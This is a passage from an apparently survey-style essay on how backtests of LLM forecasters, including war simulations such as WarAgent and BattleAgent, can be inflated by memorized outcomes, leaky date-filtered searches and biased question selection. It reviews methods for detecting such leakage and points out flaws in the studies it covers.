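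To measure how much of a forecast rests on later information, Zhang and colleagues split the model's explanation into separate claims and looked up when each became public. They then estimated how far each claim moves the forecast, averaged over the different orders in which the claims could be added (its *Shapley value*). If one leaked claim, meaning one that uses later information, moves a forecast by 0.3 and two clean claims move it by 0.1 each, the leaked share is 0.3 out of 0.5, or 60%. For the stock rankings, this share was 26% before the self-check and 10.3% after it, so even the score of 0.602 may partly reflect memory. When the models had no search tool, the share was close to zero on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, as it should be.

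The audit covers only what the model writes down, and the ceasefire forecast shows why this is a serious limit. Still, the contrast between stocks and court cases is a problem for anyone who wants to test forecasts of unprecedented wars on past surprises, because a model with no foresight could look most impressive on those surprises.

### Measuring what the model remembers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, offer a test that doesn't depend on the explanation. They start with what a good forecaster could expect from the available information, μ. The actual outcome differs from this by a surprise, ε, which nobody could have predicted:

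outcome = μ + ε.

A model that remembers something about the outcome lets part of the surprise into its forecast:

forecast = μ + γLε.

Here L is how strongly the model remembers this case, and γ is how much its memories affect its forecasts in general, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a headline justifies expecting a stock to rise by 1%, and it actually rises by 6%, so the surprise is 5 points. If L is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, the model forecasts 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 3%. Its squared error is 9 instead of the 25 it would be without memory, which makes the model look much better at forecasting than it is.

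To measure L, Gao and colleagues give the model a company's name and a date, without any news, and ask whether the stock went up or down that day. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and L is the total probability it gives to "up" and "down". In July 2020 Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the next day its share price roughly quadrupled at one point. Given only the name and that date, Llama 3.3 70B gave "up" a probability of 99.99%. A backtest that shows this model the Kodak headline and scores its forecast as correct may be measuring only recall.

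The researchers can't observe γ, but if it is above zero, meaning that memories affect forecasts, the forecasts should predict outcomes better where L is high. They had the model rate 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as bad, neutral or good. Where the model remembered nothing, a one-step higher rating was associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher. Where it was sure that it remembered, the difference was 0.30 percentage points.

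Big news could produce some of this pattern even if the model didn't use memory to make its predictions. A dramatic announcement moves the share price a lot, so a correct call is followed by a larger return, and the announcement also gets more coverage for the model to remember. But it is harder for big news to explain why the model's "up" and "down" answers to the bare date question predicted returns by themselves, since the model had no headline to reason from.

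For dates after the model's cutoff in December 2023, L fell to nearly zero. In 7,806 date questions about 2024, the model never gave "up" and "down" a combined probability of even 0.01%. Its forecasts from headlines still predicted returns, so the model had some predictive skill, and its scores from earlier years reflected both that skill and memory. Gao and colleagues also report that L no longer had a significant effect on the forecasts' accuracy, but this adds little, because L was always so close to zero that a regression could hardly have detected an effect.

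Someone testing forecasts of war could easily borrow the date question. Before showing a model the situation at the Dardanelles on the morning of March 18, 1915, they could ask it whether the fleet got through that day, and drop the battle from the backtest if its answer shows that it has memorized the outcome. The full statistical test is less useful here because it needs many cases, and there aren't thousands of comparable battles.

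### Changing the date

Another approach is to keep the facts and change only the date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave three models the American interest rate, economic growth and inflation at 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 and asked for forecasts a year ahead. They told the model that today was May 15, 2005 in one prompt and February 15, 2030 in another, with the same figures in both. Both prompts forbade it to use anything it knew about the world after May 15, 2002. If the model obeys, the two sets of forecasts should be similar, since the date alone carries no useful economic information.

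All three models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed. Their forecasts under the real and fake dates differed most around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic of 2020, the periods when a backtest would be most interesting. Given the figures for November 2008, every model forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the real date than under the fake one. DeepSeek-V3.1 often explained its lower forecasts without mentioning the crisis, by pointing out that interest rates were already very low. That sounds reasonable, but given the same low rates with a date in 2030, it treated rising inflation as the bigger danger.

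A failed test doesn't prove that the model used its memory of the future, because it might respond to dates for some unrelated reason. To check for this, Eliseev and Seleznev also compared forecasts for different future dates up to 2035. Those differences were usually, but not always, smaller. Passing the test doesn't prove that the model didn't use its memory either, because it could do so in both versions and reach the same answer.

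In a second version of the test, the model may use everything up to the forecast date. The models failed this too, but here a difference can be legitimate. A model forecasting from May 2021 knows about the pandemic, the government's response and much else that the three figures leave out. It would have no such background for a date after its training ended. So even a score on past events that doesn't depend on remembering the outcome could overstate how well the model will predict future ones, unless someone supplies the background. This may be a large part of the problem for a new war.

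### Asking whether a text was in the training data

*Membership inference* methods judge whether a model was trained on a given text. They typically use the probabilities that the model assigns to the words, which tend to be higher for text in its training data. If this worked well, a tester could check the accounts of each battle and keep only the battles that were absent from the training data.

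This approach doesn't seem to work well. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) applied five such methods to seven models and 42,800 prompts about large American companies. It tested whether the scores could pick out the models whose training text extended past a given date. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the raw scores achieved up to 0.99. But some models get higher scores than others on everything, and correcting for this lowered the results to between 0.487 and 0.537.

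They also found that one of their combined scores gave a perfect but meaningless result. The score included the time between a case's date and the model's cutoff. Since they had used the cutoff to define which cases the model could have seen, that time gap gave the right answer every time without detecting any memory. They have also withdrawn a claim from the first version of their paper that filtering out remembered cases greatly improved investment results. Their largest model had only seven billion parameters, so the methods might do better on larger models, which memorize more, but that would need a similar check before anyone relied on it.

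### When the model remembers the consequences

A model can learn how a battle ended without reading any account of it. Suppose the training text never mentions the convoy in the invented strait, but includes articles from the following months about a sharp rise in tanker insurance rates and an inquiry into the navy's losses. The model could infer from those articles that the convoy failed.

Telling a model to ignore events after a certain date often fails when those events affect the answer indirectly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that three models ignored a later fact about 82.5% of the time when the question asked for it directly, but only 19.2% of the time when the later event affected the answer without being asked about. For example, a model told to ignore everything after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020. If it answers 2021, it is using its knowledge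 of the pandemic, even though the question doesn't mention it.

Two reasoning models did much better on such questions, with success rates from about 48% to 72%. These results don't necessarily conflict with the larger gaps that Li, Wang and colleagues found, because the tests measure different things. Here the model chose between two answers and succeeded if it switched when told to forget. It could switch by working out which later event mattered and answering as if that event hadn't happened. A forecaster has no second answer to switch to and has to judge how likely an outcome was while knowing that it occurred.

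In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) got better results on a filtered set of the same questions by having models first state their cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their years. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 50.5% to 66.4%, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25.1%. They also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 wars, battles and other events had ever happened, telling it to pretend that its cutoff was no later than the year of the event. With the best prompt, it gave the required "no" 89.5% of the time. But a model may need to remember when a battle took place in order to deny knowing about it, so a high score suggests that the model is following the instruction more than that it has forgotten the event.

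Comparing scores before and after the cutoff works better because it picks up any later knowledge that improves forecasts. However, it needs many questions and doesn't show whether a model read about the convoy or the insurance rates. The date question from Gao and colleagues could miss the problem altogether, because a model might answer "unknown" when asked what happened to the convoy and still lean towards predicting failure when given a full description of the strait. The tester could also ask about insurance rates and inquiries, but would have to think of them first. Membership inference has the same weakness, since the tester must choose which texts to check. Zhang and colleagues' audit would catch the insurance rates if the model gave them as a reason.

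The fake date test suits this case best. A model can fail it without remembering the growth figure for 2009, just by knowing that 2008 was the year of a crash. But the test is hard to use on wars. Three economic figures could belong to almost any year, but a briefing that mentions battleships or a particular model of drone reveals the period, whatever date the tester puts at the top. The tester would also have to disguise the names and weapons, which may remove facts that the forecast needs.

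## What happens when a model re-runs wars it has read about?

If real wars are disguised well, researchers might be able to use them as tests even though the models have read about them. Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, where language models played the governments that went to war in 1914. They also simulated the start of the Second World War and China's Warring States period, but ran their memory checks on the 1914 simulation.

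### Eight governments and a thin disguise

In the WarAgent system, a separate copy of a language model plays each of eight countries. Each copy gets a profile of its country's leadership, armed forces, resources, history, policy and public mood, and then the news of an assassination. In each round it can wait, mobilize, declare war, send messages, or propose, accept or break alliances and treaties. Another copy of the model checks that these moves are allowed and make sense. All the countries move at once, then read the replies and move again.

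Hua and colleagues changed the names and a few facts to stop the models from reciting history. Britain became Country B, France became Country F and the Dardanelles became the Allison Strait, though the United States kept its name. The original war is still easy to recognize, because Country B is a small island with 46 million people, large colonies and a navy bigger than the next two combined, and the crisis begins when somebody assassinates the king of Country A.

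After six rounds, the study compared the simulated world with the real one of early August 1914. It scored declarations of war by dividing the number of country pairs on both the simulated and historical lists by the number on at least one of them. If a run produces four declarations and three of them are among the five on the historical list, there are six different pairs in total, so the run scores 3/6, or 50%.

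Over seven disguised runs, GPT-4 averaged 54.6% on declarations of war, 77.8% on alliances (scored by a different formula) and 92.1% on which countries mobilized. The mobilization figure is less impressive than it looks, because seven of the eight countries mobilized on the historical list, so a simulation in which every country mobilizes would score 87.5%. The list of declarations leaves out Britain's declaration of war on Germany, which came on August 4, the last day of the period. In one of the seven runs, Britain declared war on Germany, and this lowered the score.

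### Restoring the names

Hua and colleagues restored the real names and told the models to replicate history, to see what recall looks like. The table shows the average percentage agreement with real events after six rounds of the disguised runs and two rounds of the named ones.

| Model | Alliances, disguised | Alliances, named | Declarations of war, disguised | Declarations of war, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
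| GPT-4 | 77.78 | 97.43 | 54.60 | 14.17 |
| Claude 2 | 60.69 | 97.43 | 16.76 | 18.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.28 | 97.43 | 7.83 | 13.19 |

The named runs quickly converged on the real alliances, and all three models got the same score. Their declarations of war scored badly because the models included nearly every declaration from the whole war instead of only those from its first weeks, a sign of recall. The disguised runs differed between models and between runs of the same model with different random seeds, the numbers that set its random choices. Hua and colleagues concluded that the disguise had worked.

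This is good evidence that the named runs relied on memory, but much weaker evidence that the disguised runs didn't. The named runs had both real names and an instruction to copy history, so either could explain the difference. A model that recognized Country B as Britain might draw on memory for some decisions without reproducing the whole war, and its runs would then vary too. GPT-4's closer agreement with history could come from better reasoning about allies and enemies, as Hua and colleagues believe, or from recognizing the disguised countries more often. Running named countries without the instruction would help separate these explanations, as would showing each model the disguised profiles and asking which war they describe.

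### Teaching a model that the war never happened

Hua and colleagues also tried to replace GPT-3.5's memory of the First World War by training it further on 108 invented examples in which Austria-Hungary did not declare war after the assassination and the world war never happened. They reasoned that if the simulation relied on remembered history, at least some of the new runs should stay peaceful. All seven still ended in a general war.

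The published scores for this experiment measure agreement with the real war, not the false history. Agreement on alliances fell from 43.38% to 31.02% and on mobilization from 78.06% to 62.12%, but agreement on declarations of war rose from 7.83% to 15.18%. A model that acted out the false history would have declared no wars and scored zero. Hua and colleagues attribute the changes to a loss of reasoning ability during the extra training.

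They also took the result as a sign that the simulation may not depend on the training data. But the false history used real names, as in a question about what happened after the assassination of Archduke Ferdinand. Unless GPT-3.5 recognized the real country behind the disguise, it had no reason to connect that history with Country A. Even if it did, 108 examples may have been too few to outweigh everything it had read about 1914. GPT-3.5 was also a poor choice for showing reasoning, since its simulated wars made little sense even before the extra training. In one run, Britain fought both France and Russia.

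### Changing the facts of 1914

Another test for recitation is to change the starting conditions and see whether the outcome changes. When GPT-4's simulation began with a sunny day on which nothing happened, every country mobilized, but war did not break out in any of the three runs. A naval incident between Britain and Germany led to war in one of three runs, and a clash between Austria-Hungary and Russia over the Dardanelles led to war in two of three. So GPT-4 did not simply replay the war regardless of the starting conditions.

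Some of the other changes are more worrying for forecasting. Hua and colleagues cut Germany's army and navy to about a third of their real size and tripled France's. Germany still entered the war at about the same time, and France was no more willing to declare war. But when they removed the history of conflict between France and Germany, the two countries didn't fight each other. Hua and colleagues conclude that grievances matter more than military strength in decisions about war. That may be true, but the results would look the same if the model relied on the story in the profiles and gave little weight to the numbers. If a new weapon appeared in the profiles only as another number, such a model might give it little weight too.

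The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Countries declared war in the first round when prompts encouraged aggression, but none did so in ten rounds when prompts urged caution. Nobody knows how a France with three times the army would have behaved in 1914, so these experiments can show what a simulation responds to but not whether it responds correctly.

### Medieval battles and known casualties

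WarAgent stops at the outbreak of war, but *BattleAgent* (Lin, Hua and colleagues, 2024) simulates the fighting in the medieval battles of Crécy, Agincourt, Poitiers and Falkirk. Models command the two armies on a map, choosing from 51 actions such as digging trenches, charging with cavalry or retreating. They can also split their forces into smaller units with their own commanders. After every 15 minutes of simulated time, GPT-4 acts as an observer and determines how many soldiers each side has lost. Lin and colleagues removed the names, dates and places, ran each battle five times with each of three models, and compared the final losses with historical estimates.

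At Crécy, all three models gave the French heavier losses than the English, by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5, but the historical figures that Lin and colleagues quote give a factor of at least 5. At Poitiers, GPT-4 put French losses at roughly 4,000 to 6,000, which fits the estimate of about 4,500, but it put English losses at close to 2,000, while the recorded figure is about 40 men-at-arms. GPT-4 also put English losses at Falkirk at around 2,000, which matched the estimate. This match is weak evidence of good simulation, because nearly the same number was about 50 times too high at Poitiers.

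Closer agreement with the historical results would still be weak evidence of predictive ability, because GPT-4 generates the casualty figures and its training data includes accounts of these battles and many like them. The English also won all four battles, so a rule that always picks the army with English longbows would get every winner right.

The army profiles also contain hindsight. For Crécy, BattleAgent's profile of the English commander describes high morale, tactical innovations and longbows that shoot fast and can pierce armor, which gives the model much of the answer. In 1346, many French knights would have disputed the longbow's value against a cavalry charge. Crécy could test whether a model can foresee the effect of an unfamiliar way of fighting, but only if its briefing were limited to what people knew and believed before the battle.

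### The same answer every month

In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues set a task closer to ordinary forecasting. They had GPT-4 and Llama 2 predict the next month's violence in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran between 2020 and 2024. The models chose one of four labels (escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace) and estimated the number of deaths, from which the researchers derived a second label. They ran the test once with the models' stored knowledge alone and once with retrieval of recent news and conflict data.

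Without retrieval, the labels derived from GPT-4's death estimates were right in 73% to 75% of months for Ethiopia, Sudan and Iran, but their *macro-recall* makes them look less useful. Macro-recall is the share of months with a given true label that the model got right, averaged over the labels. A model that always predicts "stable conflict" gets all of the stable months right and none of the others, so its macro-recall over four labels is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25, however common stable months are.

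A second measure, *macro-precision*, confirms what happened. For each of the four labels, it takes the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct, counting an unused label as zero, and then averages the four results. If a model always gives the same answer, its macro-precision equals its accuracy divided by four.

| Country | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by 4 | Macro-precision | Macro-recall |
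|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 0.7288 | 0.1822 | 0.1822 | 0.2500 |
| Sudan | 0.7458 | 0.1865 | 0.1864 | 0.2500 |
| Iran | 0.7500 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.2500 |
| Israel | 0.4590 | 0.1148 | 0.1148 | 0.2500 |

The match is almost exact in all four countries. In Somalia, GPT-4's macro-recall is 0.3333 and its macro-precision is a third of its accuracy, as they would be if it gave the same label every month and only three labels occurred. Its estimates of deaths may have varied from month to month, but almost certainly never by enough to change the label. Nemkova and colleagues cite its 83% accuracy in Somalia, the highest of the four, as a sign that it has learned useful general patterns, but that figure shows only how common the most frequent label was. An early-warning system that gives the same answer every month is useless because it can never warn of a change.

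Retrieving news made the answers more varied. With retrieval, GPT-4's accuracy for Iran fell from 75% to 52%, but its macro-recall rose from 0.25 to 0.42, so it recognized some of the less common kinds of month. The largest reported gain, for Israel, is unreliable because GPT-4's published scores with retrieval match Llama 2's without it to four decimal places. GPT-4's scores for Ethiopia are also identical with and without retrieval, and both matches look like copying errors.

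GPT-4's training data may cover much of the test period. Nemkova and colleagues call their model GPT-4 but link to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives October 2023 as GPT-4o's training cutoff and September 2021 for older versions of GPT-4. The training period includes 46 of the 60 test months if the model was GPT-4o, and 21 if it was an older GPT-4. GPT-4o's training data would have included reports of the civil war that broke out in Sudan in April 2023, yet the model gave the same label for every month. A model can give a constant answer without foresight or memory, so the high accuracy isn't evidence of either.

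### Half a million battles

One possible remedy is to train models on more history. In January 2026, Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali presented two models for military planning in *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*. GIPFEL-I writes strategic plans and forecasts, and SANDKASTEN-I runs wargames. The researchers say the training material includes 500,000 battles and 12,000 campaigns from 1900 to 2026.

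In a test on 127 major strategic decisions from 1945 to 2020, GIPFEL-I predicted events 12 months ahead with 73.2% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for human experts and 64.1% for GPT-4. SANDKASTEN-I played the enemy in 50 historical scenarios, including Korea, the Tet Offensive and Desert Storm. Its moves matched the real enemy's with an average score of 0.85 out of 1.

All of these events happened in years that the training data covers, and Imanov and colleagues do not say that they kept the test cases out of training. Removing every history of the Tet Offensive from the training data would not be enough, because later military manuals reflect its lessons. The human score is also hard to interpret, because senior strategists would already know the outcomes of many major decisions since 1945.

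Imanov and colleagues say GIPFEL-I's training text contains 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but also that the model processed 2.048 trillion tokens in training. If both figures are right, it went through the whole text about a thousand times, which makes memorization likely. If either is wrong, the paper's other figures deserve less trust too.

A model that matches a past enemy's moves may be useful for training officers, who need a realistic opponent. But matching those moves is a poor test of forecasting a new kind of war, because the model scores best when the enemy repeats what it did last time.

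### Two ways a disguise fails

Disguising a case fails if the model still recognizes it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in the transcript of a company's conference call with investors. The remaining text was mostly ordinary business language, with mentions of a large order, a change in the tax laws and political events abroad. GPT-4o still correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It also identified every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. A model that can do this would probably recognize a country described only as an island empire with the world's largest navy.

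Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model's knowledge of the industry or period can affect its answer even when the model can't name the case.

A disguise also fails if it removes information a forecaster needs. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with placeholders in a question about solar eclipses, so more than one answer looked plausible. A low score on such a question doesn't measure the model's knowledge of astronomy. Similarly, a model may do badly on a heavily disguised battle because it lacks skill or because the disguise removed facts it needed.

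Recent military tests still rely on disguise. Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, used ten disguised battles. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, used 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945 and added two checks for recall. First, they gave each model the beginning of a scenario and discarded the scenario if the model's continuation closely followed the historical record. They also used a membership inference method, but only on openly available models, whose word probabilities they could see. The strongest models in the test, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, therefore faced only the first check. A model could still remember who won even if its continuation didn't closely follow the record.

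WARBENCH also doesn't ask models to predict outcomes. It grades the plans they recommend on choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. In one of its experiments, Claude Opus 4.6's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 out of 1 with the full briefing to 0.74 with 40% of the tactical details hidden, and to 0.52 with 60% hidden. When much of the context was missing, models often fell back on comparing troop numbers instead of becoming more cautious.

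Researchers can at least measure how well a disguise works. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tests stock-trading models with real company codes and dates, with only the codes hidden, with only the dates hidden, and with both hidden. Comparing the four scores shows how much each kind of clue helps. Ten attackers tried to recover the company and date from the fully disguised version and succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. A later section describes a test for war forecasts that combines disguise with training cutoffs.

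Share prices are easier to disguise than battles because one company's price movements can look much like another's. WARBENCH replaces specific weapons with general categories, which helps to hide which war it is but could also hide the reason one side won. Crécy would be hard to disguise for the same reason. If the briefing describes the longbow, a model will probably recognize the battle or at least the period, but if it mentions only "archers", the French charge looks much more likely to succeed.

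## How do answers leak into tests on past events, and can the leaks be closed?

Even if a model remembered nothing about a war, the test could reveal the answer. The tester picks the questions after learning what happened, and a model that searches the web for background may find pages written or edited after the fighting. Paleka and colleagues describe three routes for leakage: the choice of questions, date-limited searches, and training cutoffs that are later than developers state. They count the affected questions only for the first route and give examples of the other two.

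### Questions that give away the answer

Suppose someone had asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026. A 2025 backtest that used only questions with known answers could include this one only if the answer was no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026. A model could deduce this from the fact that it was being backtested in 2025, without any information about the queen's health.

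A question about war with a long deadline creates the same problem in reverse. A test set that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 covers outcomes from June 2023 to January 2024, and it includes the question of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Nobody could confirm a no until 2036, so any answer available by January 2024 had to be yes.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this set had resolved early in this way. In PROPHET, a set by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues (2025), at least 10% were trivial once a forecaster knew that the answer was already available. Suppose a model scores 0.20 on ordinary questions and almost 0 on trivial ones. If a tenth of the questions are trivial, its average falls by about 0.02, to 0.18, and good systems often differ by less than 0.02. Testers can prevent this by using a question only if they could have confirmed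 every possible answer by the date of the test.

Writing questions afterwards from news reports creates a different bias, because newspapers seldom mention what didn't happen. One question in a set by Dai and colleagues (2025) is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that unless a body had been found there. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the questions in the set are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call this a subjective judgment.

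For firmer evidence, they trained a small language model from 2021 on some of these questions and gave it no news. It answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%, so it presumably picked up clues from the wording. It got only 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold, another forecasting site.

### Searching the past with today's search engine

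Limiting a web search to pages from before a given date can still leak answers, because a page can keep its old date after someone updates it, and the search engine ranks old pages using later data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "October 7" among pages from before 2022, articles about conflict in the Middle East came up prominently, although most people began to connect the date with that conflict only after Hamas attacked Israel in 2023. A search for "June 18", the date of the battle of Waterloo, returned mostly general pages about the date. Such a ranking can give clues to later events even if none of the pages has been updated. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect that this kind of leak occurred, but they don't claim to have proved it.

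El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often the pages themselves leak later information. They used Google to retrieve about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, limiting results to dates before the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model that knew the answers then graded each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

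| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Some of the leaks involved questions about war. One question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a 2016 article whose main text didn't leak the answer, but the page's list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another question asked whether there would be a war between the US and Iran by 2024. Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025, and a model could infer that the answer was no because the timeline listed no war. Pages returned for older questions have also had more time to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions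 from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

The shares of questions counted as leaking depend heavily on the grader, because a question counts if even one page out of a hundred is marked as revealing the answer. If the grader wrongly marked one clean page in 200, about 39% of questions would appear to leak even if none did. The grader agreed fairly well with human judgments on 134 pages, but that sample is too small to rule out such a low error rate.

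The effect on forecasts is stronger evidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.108 with leaky pages (the paper's abstract gives 0.10) and 0.242 with clean ones. It scored 0.244 with no pages, so the clean pages hardly helped. However, El Lahib and colleagues made this comparison on only 93 questions, which they chose because at least one page revealed the answer. They also gave the model the leaky pages alone, whereas a real forecasting system would receive them among dozens of clean pages and might overlook them.

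Tao, Li and Fan (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary use in *ForecastGym*. They saved results from search services for prediction-market questions that were still open. After the outcomes were known, they repeated the searches for 60 of the questions with date filters on.

| Search results | Questions whose outcome the results all but stated | Brier score of Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved before the outcome | 10% | 0.224 |
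| Serper, date-filtered afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, date-filtered afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, date-filtered afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% in the top row is mostly grading mistakes and cases where decisive information was already public, so false alarms can't explain most of the leakage in the other rows. The difference between 0.224 and 0.194 could be chance, but the other two improvements are too large to be chance.

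Another language model can screen the pages before the forecaster sees them. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes such a system, but its filter has access to the answer to each question. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, object that this can lead the filter to remove good evidence. In one case it withheld a forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast was right.

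Their own screening model checks only the date when the information became public, and is given neither the question nor the answer. It withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. When they had it review 3,087 pages again with more effort, it found 14 that it had wrongly let through, or about one in 220. A forecasting model that is given a hundred pages per question could still be exposed to a leak on many questions.

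Screening can also make a test too easy. Paleka and colleagues point out that an updated page may originally have said something misleading. Removing the page spares the model a mistake that a forecaster at the time might have made.

### Leaks through the training cutoff

Stated training cutoffs are unreliable, as the earlier example of GPT-4o and the Biden–Xi meeting suggested, and telling a model to forget what it knows works only partly. Paleka and colleagues give no figure for how many test questions this affects. Comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff can be a misleading way to find out, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

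They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' stated cutoffs. Relative to human forecasters, four of the five still did better on the earlier half of the questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale. If the stated cutoffs are right, the models can't have read the outcomes. They probably did better because they know more about the background to events soon after their training ended. Li, Wang and colleagues found a gap of about 0.13 between early and late questions, which is twice as large, but their questions covered a longer period, so some of that gap may have the same cause.

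Zhang and Stadie also work out which questions benefit most from leakage. They assume that a leak pulls a forecast towards the outcome, as in the earlier example of remembered share prices. If it moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from p to the outcome y, the squared error becomes

(1 − w)²(p − y)².

If the convoy gets through the invented strait, the forecast of 0.2 has a squared error of 0.64. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the correct answer, to 0.6, cuts the error by three quarters, to 0.16. If the convoy fails, the error without a leak is only 0.04, so a leak can reduce it very little. Leakage therefore improves scores most on surprises, as the earlier comparison of stocks and court cases suggested.

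Researchers tested the effect of leaked answers by training two copies of a model on the same articles, except that only one copy's articles stated how events turned out. One such article per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 articles, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

A leak in a real model should appear as a sudden change in accuracy exactly at its cutoff, because knowledge of the background should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops there. One comparison, between GPT-5.5's backtest and forecasts that two earlier GPT-5 models had made before the outcomes, found a jump of 0.078. A different comparison of four models, including GPT-5.5, found no clear jump at any model's own cutoff, but it could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05.

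### Archives that stop at a date

A tester can avoid most of the trouble with search engines by storing the pages in advance. FutureSearch, a company that develops AI forecasters, reports in *Backtesting with LLMs* that it saves 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each question before the outcome exists and lets its agents search only those pages. But according to Wang and colleagues, the company's system still ranks the stored pages with a live Google search, so later events could affect which ones come first.

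*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) pairs questions from Polymarket with a tool that searches about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments written between January 2024 and January 2026. For each question, the tool returns only material from before a cutoff, which is the day before the market closed or January 31, 2026, whichever is earlier. It ranks posts by how closely their meaning matches the search, so a post's later popularity can't raise its rank. A small leak may remain because the archive leaves out posts with a vote score below five, and people may have cast some of the votes after the cutoff.

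They tested nine fairly small open models on 216 resolved markets, with and without the archive. Retrieval improved the average Brier score of eight models. Qwen3-32B had the largest proportional gain, improving from 0.234 to 0.179. The ninth model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, got worse, going from 0.256 to 0.318. A better Brier score didn't always mean more correct predictions. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.250 to 0.230, but its accuracy fell from 66.1% to 60.0%. It made more wrong predictions after reading the posts, but it was less confident in them.

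Retrieval helped most on sports, awards and trading, where Reddit users discuss concrete facts. It did the most harm on entertainment, where nearly all the questions asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart, and the answer was almost always no. Models mostly predicted no without the archive, but with it they found posts from excited fans and treated the excitement as evidence for yes.

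A new weapon can attract the same kind of excitement. On a more varied set of 287 questions, Wang and colleagues found that a news archive improved the overall scores of all eight models they tested, but helped little or did harm on geopolitical questions. They suggest that people mostly publish commentary and competing predictions before a geopolitical event.

### Which questions does Hindcast keep?

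An archive is useful only for questions it has information about, so Hindcast selects markets that its archive covers. For each of 3,427 resolved markets, a language model searched the archive, scored how strongly the posts supported the side that had won, and rated the evidence as strong, weak or none. From the markets rated strong, Ye and colleagues chose 216 that balanced yes and no answers and covered a range of topics.

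Wang and colleagues object that this favors questions that can already be answered from the archive. The effect could be large. Suppose earlier posts favored the right outcome for 70 of 100 questions about new weapons and the wrong outcome for the other 30. If the rule worked perfectly, it would keep only the 70. The table gives the average Brier score of forecasters who trust the posts to different degrees.

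| Probability given to the outcome that the posts favor | All 100 questions | The 70 that the rule keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who trusts the posts most ranks first on the 70 questions but last on all 100, behind someone who always answers 0.5. The 30 questions missing from the smaller set are the surprises, which matter most for judging how a model would do on a new kind of war.

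The real rule can't have worked this perfectly, or models that read the posts would have scored much better than 0.179. The song-chart questions got through even though the posts misled the models. When the models searched for themselves, they found strong evidence on only 20 to 100 of the 216 markets, depending on the model. So the rule probably removes some surprises and keeps others. Scoring the same models on the rejected markets would show how much difference the rule makes.

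The selection may also inflate Qwen3-32B's results in particular. Ye and colleagues used that model to rate the evidence when they chose the markets, and it also found strong evidence most often and had the largest proportional gain from retrieval.

Test questions can be selected without using their outcomes. In Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues ask a screening model whether a competent forecaster could form a well-calibrated belief from the articles. Their instructions list the question and the articles but not the answer. This rule can keep a question on which every article turned out to be wrong, though it would still drop a question about a secret operation that nobody had written about.

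### Replaying the news day by day

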